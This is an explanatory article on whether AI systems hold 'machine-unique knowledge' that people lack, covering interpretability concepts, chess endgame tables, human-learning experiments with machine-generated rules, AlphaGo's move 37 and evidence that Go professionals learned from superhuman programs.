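# Machine-unique knowledge: what AI systems may know that people do not

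## What people know, what machines know, and the difference

Machine-unique knowledge is knowledge that an AI system has and uses but no human has. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside trained systems to find out what they have learned and why they behave as they do. Some systems now outperform every expert in their field, with chess an early example, and engineers did not program everything those systems do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. So a program that beats the best human players may be using knowledge that they lack. If it is, people might be able to find that knowledge and learn it.

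It is uncertain whether AI systems know things that people do not. A machine can beat people without knowing anything they don't, and a pattern inside a machine can be new to everyone and still be wrong.

### Two overlapping sets

The usual picture of this idea comes from an invited talk that Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described two overlapping spaces, one containing the things that humans have a representation for and the other the things that machines do. She wanted to enlarge the overlap by developing a language between people and AI systems. ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of the talk, says only that such a language would be useful, though imperfect like every language.

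*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) adopts the picture to study AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and labels its parts. H is what humans know, and M is what a given machine knows. Their overlap, M∩H, is shared knowledge. H−M, or H with everything in M removed, is human-only knowledge. M−H is machine-unique knowledge, the "gap" in the paper's title.

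A supermarket chain might use a program to forecast how much of each product to order. The program and the store manager both know that ice cream sells in hot weather, so that fact is in M∩H. The manager has also heard that the school across the road will close next week for repairs, which the program's data could not reveal, so that fact is in H−M. The program might also order extra yoghurt whenever a certain combination of weekday, rainfall and last week's bread sales comes up. If the extra yoghurt sells, and no manager, buyer or retail economist anywhere has noticed the pattern, it would be a small piece of M−H.

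In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) also explained the two circles using two people and the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. A foreigner can come to understand it, but only after learning a fair amount about Korean culture. Kim expects the distance between a person and a machine to be larger, since they do not share even basics such as having a family and wanting to survive.

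The boundaries between these sets are probably less sharp than the drawing shows. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that many concepts that people and machines seem to share would differ on careful inspection. A language model's concept of sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), for example, likely differs from a person's in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. If the paper is right, M∩H consists of near matches, and its boundary with M−H depends on how much mismatch one tolerates.

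### How a network represents a concept

A neural network transforms its input through layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit produces one number, called its activation. A layer of 1,000 units therefore turns a photograph, sentence or chess position into a list of 1,000 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A representation is a pattern in these activations that stands for some feature of the input or of the world.

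Researchers mostly look for such patterns in the form of directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "furriness": if a network has a direction for it, furry things lie far along that direction and smooth things do not. A concept vector is a list of numbers v that picks out one such direction. To read off how strongly the concept is present in an input with activations z, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

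v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

A high total means the input scores high on the concept. Directions can also support a kind of arithmetic. In the best-known example, from early language models, adding a male-to-female direction to the point for "king" gave a point close to the one for "queen".

Finding the vector for a concept is easy when someone already has the concept. Kim's method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), starts with examples that people have chosen, such as pictures of striped things. Researchers run the pictures through the network, record the activations, and derive a vector for "striped" from them. They can then test whether the network's classification of an image as "zebra" is sensitive to that vector. Because people must recognize the concept to choose the examples, TCAV alone cannot find a concept that nobody has. To find such concepts, Schut and colleagues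 had to devise a search that uses no human labels.

Their search still assumes that a concept is a direction. They call this linearity assumption strong and defend it by pointing to the many concepts researchers have found this way, but they grant that it may make them overlook concepts stored in other forms. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such concepts. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, since a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Others place the numbers they add along a spiral, and one older type of network uses nested shells to encode a word's position in a sequence. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, is false. The weak version, that they represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but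 Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a non-linear feature was not one of the "some".

The survey reports that some language models represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, although they have learned both well. Linear relations seem to appear where the two terms often occur together in the training data. A search for machine-unique knowledge that looks only for linear directions can therefore miss things a model has learned. The frequency result gives some reason to worry that it would miss rare and unfamiliar things more than others, though this is a guess.

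### Representing, using and knowing

In their 2023 preprint on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues say they use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. The published version instead defines H as a human "vocabulary", which covers concepts, knowledge and the capabilities they enable, and M as the machine equivalent, though it still refers to "things only machines know". Treating representation as knowledge does little harm in chess, where bad ideas lose games. In other fields, it obscures the difference between representing a feature and using it, and between using it and knowing something true.

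In the weakest sense, a network represents a feature if someone can recover the feature from the network's activations. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a small formula that researchers train to predict the feature from the activations, z. Lee and colleagues define linear representation for a given model, layer, feature and set of inputs. The layer represents the feature linearly if there are weights W and a constant b such that the prediction Wz + b differs from the true value, on average over those inputs, by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance. A linear probe might, for example, recover yesterday's rainfall from the supermarket program's activations.

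That leaves open whether the rainfall affects the orders. Barez and colleagues note that between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued a wide range of information present in networks, and they warn that the field must still be careful about what presence alone shows. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as it should. If they edit "rain" to "dry" inside the program and the yoghurt order stays the same, the program was carrying the information without using it for that order. Lee and colleagues call representation and use "logically distinct" and think much of the literature conflates them. Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, under which a pattern of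 activity represents a property only if the system uses the information in that pattern to perform its task.

Unlike knowledge, a representation can be false, at least on most accounts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out the view of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. For Dretske, a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning, so it can be wrong afterwards. Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of her criteria for representation, because she thinks representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* rejects that criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The dispute is about definitions, and both sides can agree that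 a pattern in a network may drive its behaviour and be mistaken.

If the yoghurt pattern was a coincidence in the two years of data on which the chain trained its program, there is nothing there for anyone to know. The preprint's shorthand would still place the pattern in M−H, because the program represents and uses it and no human has ever thought of it. The region as drawn therefore mixes discoveries with errors. Telling them apart requires a test against the world, because inspecting the activations alone will not do it.

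H is loosely defined in the same way. A chess master may be able to name every idea in a winning plan and still fail to find the plan at the board. The plan was already in H if H consists of concepts, but not if H includes capabilities, so the apparent size of the gap depends on the definition.

Schut and colleagues define a concept narrowly, as "a unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" here means information that helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that it is minimal, with everything irrelevant removed. To make this testable, they required that one agent can pass the concept on to another and that the other then does better at the task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds they have not seen before. This standard is much stricter than the presence of a pattern in the activations, because a useless pattern fails it, and so do most false ones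 in a game with a clear score. The definition also excludes anything that a machine uses but that no other person or system could learn, so the method would discard it. A concept that only another machine could learn still qualifies, which leaves room for alien concepts, those that humans could not come to understand.

### Where superhuman ability can come from

An AI system that outperforms every person may not know anything that people don't. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack.

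If the supermarket program's only advantage is computing power, it outdoes the manager because it redoes the forecast for forty thousand products every night. The manager could follow any one of those calculations but has no time for the rest. If the advantage is new reasoning, everybody in the trade knows how rain affects shopping and what bread buyers tend to buy, but only the program has put the two together. In the remaining case, the program has found a regularity that matches no familiar idea.

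Schut and colleagues set computing power aside and, "for simplicity", count both new reasoning and new knowledge as superhuman knowledge. This is reasonable, because people can learn a connection they hadn't noticed between familiar ideas. But under this less demanding definition, a grandmaster who already knows every idea in a machine's plan can still count as having learned machine-unique knowledge, and readers may expect that phrase to mean something stranger.

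The sources are hard to tell apart in practice. AlphaZero combines a network, which judges a position without looking ahead, with a search through possible future moves. A move that seems to express a new idea could owe most of its strength to the search. Schut and colleagues argue that machine-unique knowledge may exist in chess because engines have played at a superhuman level since Deep Blue, the IBM computer that faced Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. But they also say that early engines worked from human knowledge and owed their superhuman strength to computing capacity. If so, a machine can outplay every human for years with little or no machine-unique knowledge.

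Even the standard example, move 37, has this problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played the move against Lee Sedol in 2016, and Kim and her co-authors regularly place it in the machine-only region. But a move is behaviour, and Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind the move that people have yet to understand.

### Looking for human concepts in machines

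Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research overlooks knowledge that only machines have. They say it has tried to "shoehorn" what machines know (M) into the part that people also know (M∩H). Researchers start from concepts they already have, look for them in the machine, and describe the machine in terms of what they find.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) probed AlphaZero for human chess concepts and recovered many of them accurately, even though the program had never seen a human game. This is good and somewhat surprising evidence that AlphaZero and people share knowledge. But it cannot reveal what else AlphaZero knows, because the researchers chose in advance which concepts to look for.

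Whether researchers find a feature in a model can depend on how they describe it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small language model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers instead trained probes to tell "my" stones from "yours", accuracy reached 99 percent in one of the middle layers. Both descriptions use human concepts, but the more obvious one was wrong. If people had no description for a concept, they would not know what to try next.

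Kim makes the complaint most sharply about her own earlier work. For years she and others developed saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly matters to a network's decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues found that maps from a trained network looked virtually the same as those from a network whose weights they had randomised, making its predictions meaningless. Later she and her co-authors proved that, for a whole class of such methods, a score of zero does not show that the network ignores the pixel. In tests on image data, these methods did about as well as guessing. In the 2023 talk she said that researchers had "pretended M is H" because they had nothing better.

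The failures are well documented, but they do not establish the diagnosis. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one reveals little about either, whether or not the trained network's concepts are all human. Kim also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the field had no clear goal against which to measure its methods, and that with one, simple sampling around an input would often have been enough.

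A chess study gives more direct support for the idea that human concepts do not cover everything a model learns. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength and whose representations they describe as "alien". The drop is suggestive, but it would also appear if the deeper layers held the same concepts in a form that the probes could not read, or no longer needed them once the model was close to choosing a move.

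### Three questions for any case

In her 2023 talk, Kim listed some reasons to doubt that anyone could study M−H. If a machine is beyond people, how would people know? Who should do the learning, when even good doctors disagree with one another? How would anyone verify that this person had learned something new? Her doubts lead to three questions to ask about any claim of machine-unique knowledge.

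The evidence that a machine knows something people don't might be a concept vector that researchers have isolated and altered, an accurate prediction whose basis nobody has traced, or just a strong move. The less researchers have seen of the machine's internal workings, the harder it is to rule out computing power or luck as the explanation.

To show that a machine knows something people do not, researchers would have to show that nobody knows it, and they always settle for a sample. Chess is unusually convenient because players have built up its knowledge over a long period, and Schut and colleagues can treat that record as a fair estimate of human knowledge (H). Most fields have no such record, and the answer depends on whose knowledge counts as human.

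In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning in Britain, set a standard for whether people can learn what a machine has learned, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. He called a learner weak if it gets better at prediction from data. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it to people well enough that they can use it correctly. The paper extends this test to research, where scientists taught by an AI system should be able to solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, hope that language models could do the teaching in conversation, adapting to what each person already knows, though they admit that superhuman knowledge is hard to validate directly.

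A pass on this last test is informative, provided that the learners improve on new problems and would not have improved anyway. A fail is much harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor or too brief, the supposed knowledge may have been an error from the start, or it may be among the things that Kim suspects current human intelligence cannot grasp.

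## Chess endgame tables: perfect answers without explanations

Chess programs can play some endings perfectly without using any concepts. They use an endgame table, a file that gives the result of best play from every possible arrangement of a few pieces, such as two kings and a rook. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, each arrangement has its own index number, which determines where its result is stored in the file. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks the move with the best result. It doesn't need to judge the position or look more than one move ahead.

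### Working backwards from checkmate

Building a table takes no skill at chess either. A programmer supplies the rules, and the computer works backwards from positions where the game is over, a method called retrograde analysis. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, began using it in the mid-1970s with his chess machine Belle. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases*, he finished the tables for five pieces (including the kings) in the mid-1980s with advice from the endgame expert John Roycroft.

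The endgame of king and rook against king is small enough to show the method. Chess players name each square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8). In this example, White has the rook, and White's king stays on b6.

1. The program finds the checkmates. With the rook on h8 and Black's king on a8 or b8, Black is in check and has no legal move. The program marks both positions as lost for Black.
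2. It finds positions in which White, to move, can reach one of those. With the rook on h1 and Black's king on a8 or b8, White moves the rook to h8 and mates. The program marks these as won in one move.
3. It finds positions in which every Black move leads to a position already marked as won for White. With the rook on h1, Black's king on a8 and Black to move, the only legal move is to b8, and White then mates.
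4. It looks again for White moves that reach a marked position. With the rook on b1 and Black's king on a8, White cannot mate at once, because the king on b6 blocks the rook's path up the board. But White can move the rook to h1, which gives the position in step 3, so the program marks this one as won in two.

When it is White's turn, the program marks a position as won for White if at least one move leads to a position already marked as won. When it is Black's turn, every move must lead to such a position. The program alternates between these two steps until a pass marks nothing new, and the positions still unmarked are draws. For larger endings, it can also start from captures that lead to a smaller ending already solved.

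The work grows quickly with the number of pieces. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) count the arrangements for queen against two bishops. Treating reflections and rotations as the same position leaves 462 legal placements of the two kings. One bishop has the 32 light squares, the other has the 32 dark squares, and the queen has all 64, so there are 462 × 32 × 32 × 64 = 30,277,632 arrangements. At one byte each for White to move and for Black to move, the table takes about 58 megabytes, enough in 1988 to make disk space a constraint. A bug in the program that builds a table can make its answers wrong, and Michie and Hayes-Michie write that the only known way to check one was to build a second from scratch and compare them.

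### Two bishops against a knight

Chess theory long held that a lone knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described in the nineteenth century. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win anyway. Roycroft published the result in 1983 in *EG*, the endgame quarterly he edited. Some of the wins take so long that in a real game the defender could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

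A player can know that the bishops win without knowing how to win with them. Donald Michie's group at the Turing Institute in Glasgow wanted to find out whether an expert could learn the winning method from the table. Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, agreed to try. He studied the ending, and the group then tested his play. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery".

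Roycroft's own account is more positive. In a letter reproduced in the report, he says that *EG* was publishing detailed descriptions of how to win, learned through "prolonged interaction" with the table. He had also divided one sample win into five phases. The two accounts are compatible, since a player can describe a method in print and still make mistakes at the board. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of endgame advice based on Thompson's tables. People could therefore get usable guidance from the tables, but it took an expert a great deal of work.

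Michie and Hayes-Michie had picked the two-bishops ending as a possible "ultra-complex domain", their term for a problem so complicated that experts have no effective concepts for it and cannot construct any. Roycroft's partial success suggested that it was too easy, so they moved on to queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest that best play allows, and asked them to divide it into phases or describe any patterns they saw. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. The report attributes the poor response to awe at the problem's complexity. That may be so, but grandmasters have other reasons to ignore a long questionnaire, and three private answers cannot show that nobody could form concepts for the ending.

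### Knowledge, or a store of answers?

In a letter, Roycroft calls Thompson's table a "total knowledge" database. Michie and Hayes-Michie use the weaker phrase "potential knowledge" for what the world's databases hold, and they complain that nobody can extract its meaning except as statistical correlations.

For Schut and colleagues, a concept must be something one agent can pass to another, who then does better at the task. An entry in an endgame table is true and useful, and anyone can copy it, but a person who memorises one can play that position and its mirror images and is no better at the next. A hundred million more entries would cover the whole ending, but nothing in them carries over from one position to another. Never giving a wrong answer is arguably not enough to count as knowing the ending, because a person reading answers from a printout would never be wrong either, and few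 people would say that this person understood it. The table's superhuman ability comes almost entirely from computing power.

However, people did learn from the table that two bishops generally beat a knight. This contradicted the accepted theory and was short enough for any player to learn in a minute. It is harder to say that the machine knew it beforehand, because no entry contains it. Somebody had to go through the results to find it, as one might go through a phone book to find the most common surname.

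Roycroft's five phases fit the picture of two overlapping sets even less well. He seems to have constructed them himself by studying the machine's answers. The program that built the table never used phases, nothing in the file corresponds to them, and they weren't part of human knowledge before he proposed them. That would mean they started out in neither M nor H. Roycroft may therefore have learned from the machine without moving anything from one set to the other, although the picture suggests that learning from a machine consists of such a move.

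### The human window

Michie thought that people's understanding of a program depends on how much memory it takes to store and how much computation it takes to run. He called the range that people can manage the human window, an idea that *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) takes up. An endgame table needs almost no computation, since one only has to look up the answer, but it is too large for anyone to memorize. A program that searches every line of play may fit on a page, but nobody could carry out its instructions by hand. A player can use something in between, such as a few rules that are short enough to remember and quick enough to apply at the board.

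Michie cared about this for practical reasons. The 1988 report argues that it is dangerous to hand air-traffic control or nuclear accident warnings to machines unless both computers and people can interpret the rules they use.

Turning a table into rules does not by itself make it simple enough for people to understand. In early work, researchers used ID3, a program that learns decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions), to predict the number of moves to a win from features of the position. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) note in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts struggled to understand the resulting trees because they were so complex.

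Michie's group therefore wanted programs that would invent the intermediate concepts as well. The 1988 report includes a session with one such program, Stephen Muggleton's CIGOL. The user entered two positions with the White rook on h1, one with the kings on c4 and d5 and the other with the kings on c5 and d6. Both were illegal because kings may never stand next to each other. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the rook on h1 and the kings on columns c and d was illegal, which the user rejected. It then created a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and labeled it "p39". When prompted for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

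CIGOL extracted a reusable idea from raw positions, which a table never does. But everybody already knew this idea, the program's version covered only two pairs of numbers, and a person had to recognise it. The result was still very far from the report's larger aim of teaching experts endings for which no human concepts exist.

### Measuring whether people learn

Michie's grades of weak, strong and ultra-strong learning let researchers test understanding. An endgame table doesn't reach even the weak grade, because it learns nothing from data. The ID3 trees reached the strong grade because they were explicit, but the experts' difficulties suggest that the trees were not ultra-strong. For the ultra-strong grade, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) requires that people taught by the machine do better than a baseline group who studied the training data alone.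 Roycroft's partial mastery is closer to that baseline than to evidence of ultra-strong learning, because he had studied the raw answers without a machine to explain them.

Muggleton and colleagues describe their study as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They took a family tree, replaced the names with two-letter codes, and presented the family relations as facts about an invented chemistry. The concept to learn, "exothermic", was actually "grandparent". A program called Metagol learned four rules for it from a handful of examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language used for the rules.

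Of these students, 22 first had to find the rule themselves from the same examples. Thirteen attempted an answer and one got it right. The researchers excluded that student from the comparison of test scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases before seeing Metagol's rules, and 5.24 afterwards. The study's remaining 21 students saw the rules without first attempting the problem and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

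No group spent the extra time on more examples alone, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But the students who had no practice still did far better than 1.76, so the rules probably explain most of it. The experiment shows that a machine can teach people a rule they failed to find. A more serious limitation for the question of machine-unique knowledge is that the researchers had planted a familiar human concept, so the rule was in H from the start.

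In a companion experiment, the researchers gave 78 students such rules and tested how well they understood them. On the hardest problem, a disguised version of "ancestor", students who correctly named what the rules described averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for the concept may have helped the students who named it correctly, or that they may have found the word because they already understood the rules.

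Explanations can also make people perform worse. Ai and colleagues tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players captured territories on islands. Their program, MIPlain, learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. The two-move rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none. The three-move rule is to make a move that creates exactly one pair and, once the opponent blocks it, leaves a position where the two-move rule applies.

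The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling initial scores. Half practised with only the correct answers, and the other half also saw explanations based on MIPlain's rules. The explanations helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made no difference to one-move wins, but the people who saw the explanations got worse at three-move wins (p = 0.005). The three-move rule is correct, and a player who could carry it out would win, so the decline was not caused by an error in the rule.

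Ai and colleagues account for these results with a measurable version of Michie's window. They suppose that a learner searches through possible sets of rules for one that fits. If there are m templates for a rule, p basic relations to fill them with, and at most j conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of n rules is

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In the island game, m was 4, and p and j were both 2. The most rules any group described in writing was four, which gives about a million possibilities. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. On this account, learners pick up only part of so large a theory, and that part misleads them. The second limit is on execution. An explanation doesn't help if using it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it, which would explain why the one-move rule didn't help.

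The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ai and colleagues estimated the four-rule limit from the same participants whose results it is supposed to explain, so the fit is not an independent prediction. They also tested three kinds of position, and after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the harm would remain significant but the benefit would not. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because most of the adults could already play it well. A small group of students who played the island game also showed no significant effect, but the comparison included only nine of them, and only two of those had learned without the explanations.

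## Move 37 and the game of Go after AlphaGo

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to build a table like Thompson's. A Go program has to evaluate positions it has not encountered before, so it is a more promising place to look for machine-unique knowledge. The most cited example is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo and the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016.

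### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. Players number the lines from the edge inwards. Stones on the third line mostly secure territory along the side, and stones further in have more influence over the centre.

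A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge, so the opponent usually gains territory there while the player gains influence over the centre. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, says that players learn from a young age to use this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which is usually thought to give away too much along the side. Silver recalls that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. His colleague Marc Lanctot says that in DeepMind's London office, the commentator Lucas Baker paused in surprise, and the staff spent the next hour or two debating what the plan could be.

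AlphaGo's model of human play estimated that a professional would choose Move 37 about one time in ten thousand, a figure that also appears in *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a paper on how stories change meanings. The board still had 325 empty points, so a person picking one at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play the move. But the figure measures only how rarely professionals would play it, and they might still have had all the ideas they needed to understand it.

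Silver also says that move 37 won the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analyzed the game in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* using KataGo, a later open-source program that is much stronger than any human. KataGo's estimate of AlphaGo's chances of winning made its largest single jump at move 50. Lee had White and played the even-numbered moves, so the jump probably reflects a mistake by him. Move 37 could still have been a good move, because a good move hardly changes KataGo's estimate if the estimate already took it into account. But the analysis gives little support to the idea that move 37 decided the game.

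### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself.

The search explores possible continuations one step at a time. In programs of this family, it follows the move with the highest total of

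Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate of winning found so far after that move, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has neglected. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 10,000 times. An untried move with a probability of one in ten thousand has a bonus of 0.01. A favourite with a probability of one half, tried 5,000 times already, has almost exactly the same bonus. A low probability therefore delays a move but does not exclude it, and if the positions after it keep scoring well, the program can end up playing it.

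Any part of this process could explain move 37. The value network may have recognised a pattern for which people still have no concept, which is how Hewitt and colleagues interpret the move. Or the search may have found a long continuation that no person could calculate, in which case the advantage was computing power. AlphaGo may also have weighed familiar ideas better. Professionals knew what a shoulder hit does and that a player can trade territory at the side for influence in the centre, but they may have undervalued the centre in positions like this one.

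Hewitt and colleagues offer the move only as an illustration and report no test of whether there was such a concept. A test would check whether the networks favoured the move without search, and then whether altering some representation inside them changed that preference. Researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero in chess, but no comparable work settles whether there was one behind move 37. Later programs show only that a network can play well without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo's network without search as competitive with top professionals in one passage and comparable to a top-100 European player in another.

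The third explanation seems to need the fewest assumptions, and it fits what happened next. Within months, according to *Language Has Two Parameters*, professionals were experimenting with early fifth-line moves. Silver says that players find the idea reasonable and that it is "part of Go knowledge now". They learned it from game records, without access to AlphaGo's activations, so it was probably not far from what they already knew. But players can learn when a move works without learning the program's reason for it. Silver could be right, and so could Hewitt and colleagues, if the move has entered human knowledge (H) but whatever led AlphaGo to it has not.

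### What professionals learned

Silver gives a second example, from AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that people had refined over centuries. It then abandoned some of them for its own variations, which professionals now study and use. The rediscovered sequences are good evidence of shared knowledge (M∩H), and the new ones are at least candidates for machine-unique knowledge that people then learned.

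In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on human play up to 2021. They scored more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals since 1950, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo chose its own alternative and estimated the chance of winning after both. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move led to a 55 percent chance and the professional's to 52 percent, the professional's move scored 97. Scores stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

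For each game, the researchers also found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. As records accumulate, this move should come later, and for decades it did. After the superhuman programs appeared, it started coming earlier.

Their regression compares these novel moves with the rest, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. After the programs appeared, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60. Novel moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than the others, so the gap narrowed to about 0.09, but novel moves were still worse on average.

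Professionals could have achieved much of this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 percent of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21. So did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. The increase in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from computer games to the database, so that human copies of those moves no longer counted as novel.

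These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised moves, but players could still have memorised a good deal. A joseki occupies one corner, so a player can use a memorised one even when the whole-board position is new. A player might also remember a program's second choice, which would not count as a match. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large set of professional games, found that after 2016 agreement with AI moves rose very significantly in the first 50 moves of a game and much less in later moves. It attributes the difference to later play being hard to imitate. Professionals probably memorised some moves and understood others, and neither study can show which they did for any particular idea.

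Professional play was also changing before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo predict who would own each part of the board, placed a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of connections, which is high when one move can affect many areas at once. Professional games became more tense over the period (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002) and moved closer to the level of games between strong programs. The rise peaked in 2016–2019 but began around 2008, when programs were still far weaker than professionals.

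Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with early search programs such as Crazy Stone. That is possible, but players had much less to learn from those programs, so part of the trend may have another cause. High tension also isn't in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games and random play score even higher. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) adds to the doubt by reporting that superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly when viewed against four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was falling well before AlphaGo.

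### An experiment on machine discoveries

Go history has no control group, because the programs became available to the whole profession. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, created one with 1,155 people recruited online. Participants moved ten times through a network of 12 points, where each link gained or lost them points. A cautious player could take ten links worth 200 each and finish with at most 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50, which opened the way to links worth 400:

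3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without being told which were machines. Participants watched and copied that player's moves on four networks, tried each network themselves, and played new networks for the next generation to learn from.

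None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy alone. Only one of 600 people in the all-human populations did, and four others then learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, which started with machines, 90 percent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy survived in every later generation in 9 of these 15 populations and died out in the other 6. Participants in later generations of the mixed populations averaged about 309 points more than those in all-human ones. This advantage shrank from about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines to about 229 in the last.

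Between 30 and 50 percent of the people in these later generations also wrote that one should deliberately accept losses, while almost nobody in the all-human populations did. Every network was new to them, so they had learned something general. This is much better evidence of understanding than the Go records.

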